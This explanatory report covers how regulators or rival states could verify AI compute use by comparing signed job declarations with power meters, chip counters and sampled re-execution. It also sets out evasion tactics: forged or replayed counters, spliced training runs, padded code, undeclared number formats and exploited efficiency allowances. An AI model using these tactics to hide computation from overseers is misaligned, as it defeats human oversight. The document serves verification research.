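# Verifying AI compute use by cross-checking declared jobs, power meters and chip utilisation counters

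## What is being measured, and which signals exist

Compute verification means having an outside party, the verifier, check how much computing an AI operator has done and what the computing was for. ("Compute" is the field's word for computing power and its use.) The operator runs the AI hardware and declares what it does, and the verifier checks that declaration. Part of the literature calls the operator the "prover", a term from computer security. An operator can be a company or a state, and a verifier can be a regulator, an international body or, between rival states, the other side.

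Suppose an operator declares that a cluster of 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) spent a month answering chatbot users' questions with a finished model. The verifier wants to know whether the cluster also trained a new model that month. Testing the chatbot cannot show this, because the cluster could have done both. The verifier can compare three records: the operator's signed job declarations, the hardware's electricity use, and the chips' reported utilisation figures. Most of the direct evidence on how reliable such records are when an operator cheats dates from 2026 and comes from single GPUs or simulated data centres.

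### Operations, number formats and peak rates

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. Every chip has a peak rate, measured in FLOP/s, which depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip spends on each number and how it uses them. fp32 takes 32 bits, fp16 takes 16, and int8 stores whole numbers in 8. Shorter formats are faster but less precise. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) list the peak rates of NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, as 19.5 trillion operations per second in fp32 on its general-purpose cores, and 312 trillion in fp16 or 624 trillion in int8 on its "tensor cores", which NVIDIA built for matrix arithmetic. An int8 operation is strictly an integer operation, not a FLOP, but it does useful AI work, and Kimpson and colleagues count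 it.

If the 10,000 chips are A100s, they can perform at most about 8 × 10²⁴ fp16 operations in thirty days, or twice that in int8. Real workloads perform fewer, often far fewer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the utilisation of AI chips anywhere from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the quality of the software. An honest month of serving a chatbot on this cluster could therefore total less than 10²³ operations or about 7 × 10²⁴, and the description "served a chatbot" would be accurate in either case. A hidden training run at half the peak rate, a common figure for training, would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations over the full month.

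The usual measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the number of model operations per second divided by the chip's peak rate. Model operations are those the algorithm requires. The chip usually executes more operations than this, for instance because a training program recomputes a result when fetching the stored copy would take longer. A power meter responds to all the operations the chip executes (hardware operations), while a declaration may list model operations, so comparing the two requires a conversion.

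### How training and inference differ physically

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, while inference uses them without changing them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs data through the model to get a prediction. In the backward pass, it calculates how each weight contributed to the error. The optimiser update then adjusts the weights. Inference has only the forward pass.

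The update matters most for detection. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, to limit its speed, so the arithmetic circuits do less work and the chip's power draw briefly drops by a large amount. They recorded this drop on a single NVIDIA H200.

Inference has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the user's prompt, many tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. This phase is brief, but it involves a lot of arithmetic and draws a lot of power. During decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time and draws less power.

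Large training runs also produce a power cycle that a single chip does not show. Thousands of GPUs each process a share of the data, then must exchange results before any can continue. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes power that is high while the chips compute and low while they communicate, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Grid and data-centre operators already treat these swings as an engineering problem. In the paper's model, chatbot traffic has no such cycle because requests join and leave the batch at every step. However, the model is a simulation, and the researchers chose the strength of the inference fluctuations themselves. They also acknowledge that a meter of this kind detects a periodic schedule rather than training itself, so another load with a similar cycle would trigger it.

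### From the grid feed to the chip

Electricity enters the site at the grid feed. Some of it is used for cooling and lighting or lost in conversion, and the rest goes to the computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.25, for example, a fifth of the electricity from the feed never reaches a computer. In each rack, a power distribution unit supplies electricity to the servers. A power supply unit inside each server converts it to low-voltage direct current, which cables carry to the GPU, ordinary processors, fans and network chips. The GPU board has its own power sensor, which software reads through NVML, NVIDIA's standard interface for utilisation, power, temperature and clock speeds.

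A meter can sit at several points along this path.

| Position | What the reading covers | Who controls the reading | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid feed of the building | All computers, cooling and losses | Verifier, if it owns and seals the meter | Everything that is not a GPU needs estimating and subtracting |
| Distribution unit of a rack or server | GPUs, other processors, fans, network parts | Verifier, on the same condition | Less to subtract, but many more meters |
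| Supply line of a single GPU | That GPU's draw | Verifier, with access inside the server | One sensor per chip, perhaps a changed server design |
| Sensor on the GPU board | That GPU's draw | Operator, whose software does the reading | Operator could forge the figures |

Wall power is electricity measured at the rack or the facility feed, outside the chips. Baker and colleagues say a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole building, whereas metering each chip precisely could require thousands of small devices fitted between chips and power supplies. Metering each chip leaves less room for error. Time resolution involves a similar trade-off. In their facility study, Kimpson and colleagues assume that a meter suitable for retrofitting takes around ten readings a second, behind power equipment that may smooth the signal. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe on the H200 provided ten million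 readings a second.

That probe is a sensor clamped around the GPU's supply cables. It records only changes in the current faster than 34 cycles per second, not the steady level underneath. Kimpson (2026) used the same type of probe in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* and notes that it also lacks a voltage channel, so it measures current rather than power. The most detailed recordings in this literature therefore cannot be added up into an energy total, and a verifier who wanted both the total and the detail would need two instruments.

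### The three signals and who could falsify them

A **job declaration** is the operator's signed statement of which work ran on which chips, when, and with how many operations. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, the operator would also submit model weights, data and code, through technology that lets the verifier run checks without taking a copy. A valid signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the declared work ran. The operator can invent a job, misstate its size or, most simply, leave one out.

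**Power readings** are the only record that can reach the verifier without passing through the operator's chips or software. Every operation uses energy, so a wall meter's total gives some indication of the work done. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values the chip multiplies and its voltage. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the operator sets all of these, while an external meter registers none of them separately. Falsifying the reading requires tampering with the meter or routing electricity around it. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and cross-checking the readings against the cooling equipment and heat output. Even without touching the meter, an operator can free up power for extra work, for example by slowing fans or lowering clock speeds.

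**Utilisation counters**, generated by the chip and its driver, record how busy a part of the chip was over some interval. They do not count operations. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses NVML readings because they are always available and collecting them does not slow the job. But software under the operator's control reads the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could therefore report made-up values, or replay readings from a permitted job while running a different one.

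An operator who falsifies either the declaration or the counters can usually make the other match, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between the declaration and a power meter in the verifier's custody. None of the three records covers chips that the operator never registered with the verifier.

In compute accounting, the verifier estimates how much computing the hardware did, or could have done, and checks how much of it the declared jobs account for. In practice, some will be left over, and the verifier has to judge whether that remainder is large enough to include a forbidden training run.

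### How much, what kind, and whether it was the declared work

"Did the cluster only serve a chatbot?" runs together three questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others open.

Energy use is the natural evidence for how much computation ran in total, since chips cannot do arithmetic without using energy. But a small amount of computation that uses a lot of energy per operation can draw the same power as a large amount that uses little. Kimpson and colleagues set out to calculate how much work could be hidden this way.

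To identify the kind of computation, how the signal changes over time matters more than its total. Useful patterns include the dip at each optimiser update and the one-second cycle of a large training run. Researchers usually use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled recordings of training and inference and then sorts new ones. It can recognise training within seconds without indicating how many operations the training used. It also depends on the examples it learned from, so an operator may try to disguise the workload in a way those examples don't cover.

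Kimpson uses a signature check to test whether the work was what the operator declared. The verifier records the permitted work on the operator's own hardware (in his experiment, prefill, decode and an idle GPU) and afterwards flags anything that departs from those recordings. The verifier needs no examples of forbidden work. The weak point is the reference recordings, which may be incomplete, or which the operator may have corrupted by running training while the verifier was recording.

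The chatbot case shows that a declaration can be right about one thing and wrong about another. If the operator served a different model from the one it named, the declaration is false even though the kind of work is as declared and the amount may be close. If the operator declared one small training run and carried out ten, a classifier that reports "training" is right every time but misses the violation, because only the quantity was misdeclared.

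### Who would use such checks

Whether a law with a compute threshold applies depends mainly on how much compute was used. Executive Order 14110 of 2023, the first prominent American example, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The example cluster, working in fp16 at half its peak, would need about two and a half months to pass the European threshold and about two years to pass the Californian one. These thresholds apply to a model's whole training, so a verifier would have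 to add up compute over many months, and possibly several sites, to tell whether a model had passed them.

As of late 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was still under revision in the House, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that California's act took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and metering an operator's chips would go considerably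 further.

Cloud providers have a more immediate use for the checks because they rent out the hardware and already hold records of it. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that billing data and basic technical data would probably let a provider estimate how much compute a customer used and whether the job was large-scale training. But some AI developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the companies that do, so the same firm may both verify its customers and need verification by a regulator. Rental also matters for export control. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

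An international agreement would place the heaviest demands on verification, because the operator might be a state with every means of concealment. Rahman and Tajdari cite a proposal under which the parties would monitor and restrict or ban training above certain thresholds but leave inference unrestricted, so the type of work would matter as much as the amount. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists tamper-detecting power meters among the devices that could be installed in existing data centres, but notes that they cannot confirm what is being computed. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance with rules on the use of thousands of chips over several months. They also expect both chip-based and external checks to remain open to circumvention until substantial further research is done.

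## Signed job declarations and how compute is counted

An operator that reports "we trained a language model on 4,000 chips in March" has made a declaration, but a verifier can do little with it. To compare the job with a power meter, the verifier has to know which chips ran it and when. A legal threshold calls for an operation count, and testing that count takes a route back to the program, the data and the model. A useful job declaration would contain at least these fields:

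| Field | What the operator enters | What the verifier can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identities | Serial numbers of the chips that ran the job | Find the right meters; spot two jobs that claim the same chip at once |
| Start and end | Times for each group of chips | Count chip-hours; read off the energy for the same interval |
| Code and data hashes | Short fingerprints of the program and its data | Confirm later that the operator has produced the files it declared |
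| Model hashes | Fingerprints of the weights before, during and after the job | The same, and pick starting points for re-running part of the job |
| Number format | For instance 16-bit or 8-bit | Look up the peak rate; estimate the energy per operation |
| Operation count | Model operations, and hardware operations where they differ | Compare with a threshold, and with what the chips could have done |

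Re-running a job exactly requires more detail, because GPUs round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, an American non-profit), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, lists five things the operator would have to record: the chip model, the exact weights, how the operator split the model across chips, the software versions, and the batch size (how many requests the chips process together). Only the batch size changes while a model is serving users, so during that time the operator would need to log just one whole number per forward pass.

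### What a signature and a hash prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and the same file always gives the same string. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string, or to reconstruct a file from its string. An operator can therefore hand over the hash of its model weights and keep the weights secret. The hash also commits the operator to those weights, because only the original file will match if the verifier later asks for them.

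For a whole declaration, the procedure runs like this:

1. The operator writes the declaration, with hashes in place of the confidential files.
2. It signs the text with a private key that nobody else holds.
3. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key and notes the time of receipt.
4. At some later date the verifier asks for one of the files, hashes it and compares the result with the declaration.

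The signature shows that someone with the operator's key approved this exact text by the time it was received. The matching hash shows that the file existed in this form by then. Neither shows that any chip ran the program, so the operator can still invent a job or leave one out.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that developers prove facts about a training run without revealing the model. They also note that a developer that produces every cryptographic commitment itself can fabricate a consistent set for what they call "phantom computations". They therefore add a device, outside the developer's control, that hashes the traffic between servers during the run.

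Commitments still help because they stop the operator from changing its account later. If the operator doesn't know which records the verifier will pick, it must prepare a convincing false file for every false hash before it sends the declaration. The operator can also reveal one batch of training data and keep the rest private. It hashes each batch, then hashes the hashes together in pairs until only one remains (a Merkle tree). To show that a particular batch belonged to the dataset, it discloses that batch and a few intermediate hashes.

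### Shavit's scheme: snapshots, transcripts and sampled re-execution

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme that tries to tie the declaration to something that physically happened on a chip. Much of the later work builds on this scheme. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

The chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly freeze the chip at random moments, copy the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage, and keep a hash of the copy. The timing must be random because an operator that knew the schedule could swap in a harmless model's weights just beforehand. In a large training run, each chip holds only a slice of the weights, but a slice has millions or billions of values, determined almost entirely by the training data, settings and random seed. A hash of the slice can therefore identify the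 run.

The operator would also save a transcript of the training: the settings, the data in the order it was used, and checkpoints (copies of all the weights, saved at intervals). For every hash that the verifier finds on a chip, the operator would have to supply a transcript of the training that led to it.

Re-running the whole transcript would cost as much as the original training. Instead, the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. It loads the earlier one, trains on the declared batches in between, and tests whether the weights it gets, W′, are close enough to the declared later checkpoint W:

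‖W − W′‖ < ε

The test allows a tolerance ε because hardware noise makes even an honest repetition differ from the original. Shavit took the test from proof-of-learning, a method Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for showing who trained a model. To protect trade secrets, the operator would at first hand over only hashes of the transcript. The data itself would go into a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection.

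An operator with unlimited physical access to its chips could probably defeat the firmware, so Shavit adds physical inspection of a random sample of them. An inspector would check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. The sample can be fairly small, since one incriminating chip is enough. When inspections come round once per period of T days, the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in a forbidden run and holds a snapshot of it is at least

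q = H / (a · T · C) × (1 − e^(−f·T))

Here H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day, T is also the length of the run, C is the number of chips the operator owns, and f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. Inspecting s chips misses the run with probability (1 − q)^s, so a detection probability p requires s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q). Training Google's PaLM took 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If an operator has 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and takes one snapshot per chip every ten days, catching a run of that size within 30 days with 90% probability takes about 245 inspections a month, or roughly 3,000 a year. For a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Shavit's figure is 60 inspections a year.

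These figures are guaranteed only for runs of at least twice the threshold H. Snapshots from the first H operations cannot show that a run exceeded the threshold, because the operator could have stopped at H.

Shavit estimates that roughly 230 inspectors could watch for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP across ten million chips worldwide. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

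The transcript check is the least settled part. Later papers had already shown how to fool the original proof-of-learning test, and Shavit's setting is harder because the operator knows the true transcript and might put more resources into a forgery than it put into the training. It could claim that a logged snapshot was the random starting weights, or report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Requiring operators to generate all starting weights from a short seed with a known formula would prevent them from splitting runs this way. A stronger measure is to have the operator commit to its settings and data before training starts, since nobody can fit a false transcript to a snapshot that doesn't exist yet. But this doesn't obviously work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it trains, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues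 describe reinforcement learning as increasingly important to the most capable models.

### What re-execution can miss

According to Baker and colleagues, a re-execution check has to establish both that the declared program produces the declared result and that the operator could not feasibly have produced the declaration without running the program. Re-running samples can establish only the first. Ruling out forgeries requires further constraints on what the operator may declare.

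For example, an operator could join segments from several different training runs and present them as one. Every segment would pass re-execution, and a random sample would probably miss the few joints. The verifier could catch these by checking every segment with a test that takes little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. An operator could also submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data file. The verifier could therefore require the code to have the structure of real training, with a forward pass, a backward pass and a simple update rule, each of which it can test separately. It could also require a random data order that it can confirm, and check that each checkpoint has memorised the data most recently used to train it. Baker and colleagues note that few experiments have tested these defences and that new attacks may emerge.

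One constraint is a limit on the computing power available for forging transcripts. If the verifier knows that the operator has no large amount of unexplained compute, it can conclude that the operator didn't use much to forge one. Compute accounting would provide that knowledge, but it relies on re-execution to confirm the declared jobs, so a serious flaw in either method weakens both.

### The MIRI design: commitments first, questions later

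Cankaya's design gathers evidence from the network rather than the chip, so it would work with existing AI chips without trusting their firmware. The design assumes two rival states, each with excellent hackers. It has not been built. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks experts for corrections.

1. Network taps, simple devices on the cables leading into and out of a group of AI servers, copy all the traffic and hash it in small groups of packets without interpreting it.
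2. The hashes go to both parties. The operator recomputes them from its own copy, to make sure the tap is sending out nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest that states which hashes belong to which job (a chatbot answer, say, or a file download).
4. At any later time the verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the operator to produce the data behind them.
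5. The data enters an isolated room in the operator's own facility. There, at least three computers, one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party, check it against the hashes and the manifest and re-run the computation.
6. A verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree.

The manifest serves as the job declaration. The verifier doesn't have to trust it, because the re-run checks a sample of its entries. If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the challenge. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the job, or a bit may have flipped. Cankaya concedes that the cause can't be determined from the mismatch alone, and leaves the procedure for investigating mismatches to be negotiated.

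Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. If a fraction p of the records is false and a check always detects a false record, n checks will catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 3,000 checks find no false records, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, whether the operator has a million records or ten billion.

However, a hidden training run could account for only 0.1% of the records while taking up a large share of the chips' time. A chatbot sends a steady stream of text over the monitored cables, but a training job exchanges most of its data between chips inside the group, where the basic design has no taps. For training, Cankaya proposes tapping the much faster links between chips or drawing the boundary around the whole cluster, and adding some accounting of how busy the hardware was, which the draft leaves for a later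 version.

Cankaya expects that a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would reveal too little to prevent covert development, and so wants evidence that identifies every forward pass. Totals are still needed to enforce a law that sets a compute threshold, though they are nearly useless for enforcing a treaty that bans certain uses of a permitted model.

Keeping records that somebody can re-run adds overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the overhead of making training exactly repeatable at 1.6–8.2% of the run, based on a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. For a 405-billion-parameter model, one copy of the weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of the last hundred steps takes 81 terabytes. They estimate the total overhead at that scale at 2–10%, but nobody has measured it. Cankaya proposes instead to let the chips round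 as normal and reproduce the rounding in software afterwards, and has demonstrated this for inference on one 4-billion-parameter model, using an emulator not yet optimised for speed.

### Two ways to count operations

All these schemes need an agreed way to count compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods for working out whether a model has passed the AI Act's thresholds.

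The first starts from the model. For a large language model of the standard dense type, in which every parameter (another word for weight) is active for every token, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the structure of a training step. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass needs about twice as many, because it works out how the error depends on the weights and also on the intermediate results. Inference, which has no backward pass, costs about 2 operations per parameter per token. Many recent models are not dense. Kimi K2, for example, has roughly a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion of them for any one token, so putting the full trillion into the formula would overstate its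 compute about thirtyfold.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip, and U the average utilisation. Developers may use any method if, in their best judgement, its estimate is accurate to within 30%. They are to count all operations equally, whatever the number format.

The European Commission also specifies what belongs in the total. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers need not count compute for evaluations, failed experiments whose results they discard, training auxiliary models (such as one that scores the main model's answers), or recomputing intermediate results to save memory. These exclusions may make sense for classifying a model, but the chips still do the excluded work, so a developer could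 report its training compute correctly and leave much of its cluster's activity unexplained. For compute accounting, the operator would have to declare the excluded work as separate jobs.

### A 4,000-GPU example

Suppose an operator declares that 4,000 H100s trained a model with 50 billion parameters on 9.1 trillion tokens in 20 days, using a 16-bit format. The guidelines take the H100's peak rate as 989 trillion FLOP per second (989 TFLOP/s). At an MFU of 40%, the hardware method gives

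4,000 × 1,728,000 s × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and the model method gives

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (9.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is about a quarter of the European threshold for systemic risk, and slightly more than PaLM.

The two results may match only because developers normally calculate the MFU from the model's operations, which guarantees agreement. The comparison is a test only if the inputs come from different sources. A verifier could count the chips and hours itself, look up the peak rate, and confirm the parameters and tokens by re-execution. It could then calculate the MFU and judge whether it is plausible. If the operator had declared a 20-billion-parameter model on the same tokens, chips and days, the MFU would come out at 16%, which would mean that either the software was poor or the chips were also doing other work.

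A 30% margin is wide for this purpose, because 30% of 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice what Shavit lists for training GPT-3. The number format matters even more, because the H100's peak rate in 8-bit formats is about twice its 16-bit rate. An operator that declares 16-bit work but computes in 8-bit could finish in about half the time and use the chips for other work during the remaining ten days.

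The chips will have executed more than the 2.7 × 10²⁴ model operations if the training program recomputed intermediate results. A program that saves memory by repeating the entire forward pass adds 2 operations per parameter per token, which raises the 6 in the formula to 8:

8 × (50 × 10⁹) × (9.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Recomputing the whole forward pass leaves the model operations and the MFU unchanged, but the chips execute a third more operations, and their hardware utilisation is 53%. Programs that recompute only part of the forward pass add fewer operations. A verifier that estimates 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations from the power draw and reads 2.7 × 10²⁴ in the declaration will therefore find a gap of 9 × 10²³ operations even if nobody has cheated.

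### Three ways to balance the books

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare declared work with what the hardware did. All three depend on re-execution having confirmed the declared operations, but they differ in what else the verifier has to assume.

**Chip-hours at an assumed efficiency.** The verifier counts the hours during which the chips were active, for instance with a meter on each server's power supply. It then works out how many chip-hours the declared job should have taken:

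chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed MFU)

Checking a declared job against chip-hours requires a good estimate of the best model FLOP utilisation (MFU) the operator could have reached. In the example, the chips were active for 1.92 million chip-hours over 20 days. If the verifier assumes an MFU of 40%, the declared job accounts for all of them. But if the operator can reach 50%, it can finish the job in 16 days and use the other four for something else, which at the same efficiency gives it about 7 × 10²³ hidden operations. To be safe, the verifier could assume 50%, but then an honest operator running at 40% can account for only 80% of its chip-hours and looks suspicious.

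**Operations estimated from power.** The verifier estimates the hardware operations from the power draw and compares them with the declared model operations, increased by an allowance for recomputation. It has to know how many operations the chips perform per unit of energy and cap the allowance. With no allowance, the declaration of the example's honest operator falls short of the estimate by the 9 × 10²³ operations it recomputed. If the allowance is a third, an operator that secretly stores its intermediate results can use 9 × 10²³ operations for other work. Forbidding recomputation would prevent this, but Baker and colleagues expect that it would make training much less efficient. The method suits inference better, because inference normally involves no recomputation.

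A power reading may also fit more than one job. Suppose one server's reading fits either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another server's reading fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator that ran B on the first server and A on the second performed 400 operations, but it can declare the reverse and report only 200 without contradicting either reading. Baker and colleagues would counter this by requiring operators to assign jobs to servers efficiently, which honest operators have reason to do anyway.

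**Matching the physical signature.** The verifier counts a chip-hour as explained if its pattern of power draw or data traffic resembles the declared job's expected pattern. This requires a trustworthy recording or model of that expected pattern. It also assumes that nobody can run the job in fewer chip-hours while producing the same pattern. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether such attacks work.

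A verifier can combine these methods, except that for training, the cautious versions of the chip-hour and power methods rest on assumptions that Baker and colleagues consider inconsistent with each other. The chip-hour version assumes very efficient software, while the power version assumes that the program recomputes nothing. Signature matching works well with the chip-hour method because a new technique that raises efficiency may also change the power pattern.

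Inefficient declared work is a bigger problem for inference than for training. Suppose the same 4,000 H100s spend the 20 days serving a chatbot at 10% MFU, and better software could serve the same requests at 40%. A quarter of the chip-hours would then be enough, and the rest could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, three-quarters of the training run in the example. The verifier can't just demand 40%, because operators have a legitimate reason to avoid the large batches that make inference efficient, which is that they make users wait. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed efficiency on what similar clusters have achieved and helping honest operators to reach it, though between rival states that help would mean transferring technology.

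An operator could also inflate its declared work on purpose. It might claim to have run the same job twice, which the verifier can catch by looking for near-duplicates. It might declare a large model for answers it could have predicted with less compute, which the verifier can counter by also asking for the model's intermediate results. Or it might pad its code, submitting a program full of calculations that don't affect the output and that it skipped in the original run. When the verifier re-runs the program, the output matches and the operation count appears correct. Baker and colleagues regard padding as the hardest of the three to prevent, but they propose searching the code for unused calculations and checking whether the model performs as well as its declared compute would predict.

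Re-execution also helps the verifier account for honest inefficiency. If the verifier re-runs samples of the job on the same type of chip, it can measure the declared program's running time and energy use instead of guessing them. These measurements also tighten any bound on hidden work that the verifier derives from a power meter.

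## How much undeclared computation an energy reading can exclude

A power meter measures energy and a job declaration lists operations, so comparing them requires converting one into the other. Baker and colleagues proposed doing this but warned that no simple method exists for deducing a chip's rate of computation from power readings, though they thought small margins of error might be feasible for any given workload. Baker then worked with Kimpson and Graham to find out how large the margin is when the verifier can't be sure of the workload. Their paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, appeared in October 2026 and was revised that November.

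Kimpson and colleagues express the margin as β, the hidden-compute bound. This is the most undeclared computation that a power record cannot exclude, as a fraction of the machine's peak capacity in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the reading is consistent with any amount of undeclared work up to a tenth of that capacity. For NVIDIA's A100, they calculated a β of 1.16 for a verifier that knows little beyond the energy total, and 0.059 under nearly the most favourable conditions they considered. They measured single GPUs and give no bound for a whole data centre.

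### Why one reading fits many workloads

The calculation starts from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

P = r · F + P₀

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy per operation. P₀ is the overhead, the power drawn whether or not the chip is computing. The picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule, is a convenient unit for r because a chip that performs a trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each uses one watt for them.

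The energy per operation, r, depends on what the chip is doing, so the verifier cannot calculate the exact number of operations by subtracting the overhead P₀ and dividing by a fixed r. Suppose 300 watts of an A100's draw goes into computation. The chip could be performing 200 trillion operations per second at 1.5 pJ each or 300 trillion at 1 pJ each, and the meter reading would be the same in either case.

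Most of an operation's energy goes into switching circuits between 0 and 1. The cost depends on how many circuits switch, how much charge each one moves, and the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues therefore treat r as a product of four factors:

r ≈ number format × operand values × data location × voltage²

Clock speed does not directly change the energy used per operation, because a faster clock raises power and the number of operations per second in the same proportion. It matters only indirectly, since a chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, and a higher voltage increases the energy each operation uses.

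Number format has by far the largest effect. On the A100, energy per operation differed by a factor of 13.5 between int8 and fp32. Some chips can also compute the same result in two ways that use different amounts of energy. NVIDIA's GB200 can compute an fp32 matrix product with its fp32 circuits or assemble it from multiplications in bf16, a 16-bit format. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports that, for matrices of 2,048 rows or more, the bf16 route was about 40% more power-efficient on average. A verifier who checked only the result wouldn't know which energy figure to assume.

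Operand values are the numbers the chip multiplies. Few circuits switch when it multiplies zeros repeatedly, but many do when the bits keep changing. This alone raised the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88 in the A100 measurements, and other laboratories have found effects of similar size. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, observed power differences of up to 67% on an A100 running the same algorithm on matrices of the same size. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the case with random values, which drew more power, also ran about 4% slower, so it used about 74% more energy per operation. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made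 for the Chinese market, drew less than 200 watts when multiplying zeros but quickly reached its 350-watt limit with random numbers.

Data location made a difference of only 4%, but that figure applies to a favourable case. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses values for the H100 of 0.52 pJ per fp16 operation and 11.68 pJ per bit fetched from main memory. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 360 operations. In a large matrix multiplication, the chip uses each number about two thousand times, so fetching it adds little to the total energy.

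Chatbot decoding is less favourable. When a model answers a single user, the chip uses each weight it fetches for only one multiplication and one addition, so on these figures fetching alone would use about 93 pJ per operation. A batch of 100 requests shares each fetch, which reduces this to about 1 pJ. Kimpson and colleagues expect data location to matter much more for this kind of work, but they didn't measure it. Cankaya proposes that operators log batch sizes for re-execution, and these logs would therefore also help a verifier interpret the power reading.

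They had to estimate the effect of voltage because the computing platform they used did not let them set the clock. Supply voltages vary by roughly 10% either way and energy rises with the square of the voltage, so energy can vary by a factor of about (1.1/0.9)² ≈ 1.5. Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, varied clock speeds and power caps on four GPU models, including the A100. They found that power rises non-linearly with clock speed and that the efficient range depends on both the workload and the chip. A single factor of 1.5 for every job is therefore only a rough guess.

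### The energy limit and the capacity limit

To turn this variation into a bound, the verifier needs five quantities:

- h, the declared utilisation: declared operations divided by the number the machine could have performed in the declared format at its peak rate
- r_lo and r_hi, the lowest and highest plausible energy per declared operation
- r_cov, the lowest plausible energy per undeclared operation
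- ΔE₀, the difference between the highest and lowest plausible overhead energy
- γ, the peak rate in the format of the undeclared work divided by the peak rate in the declared format

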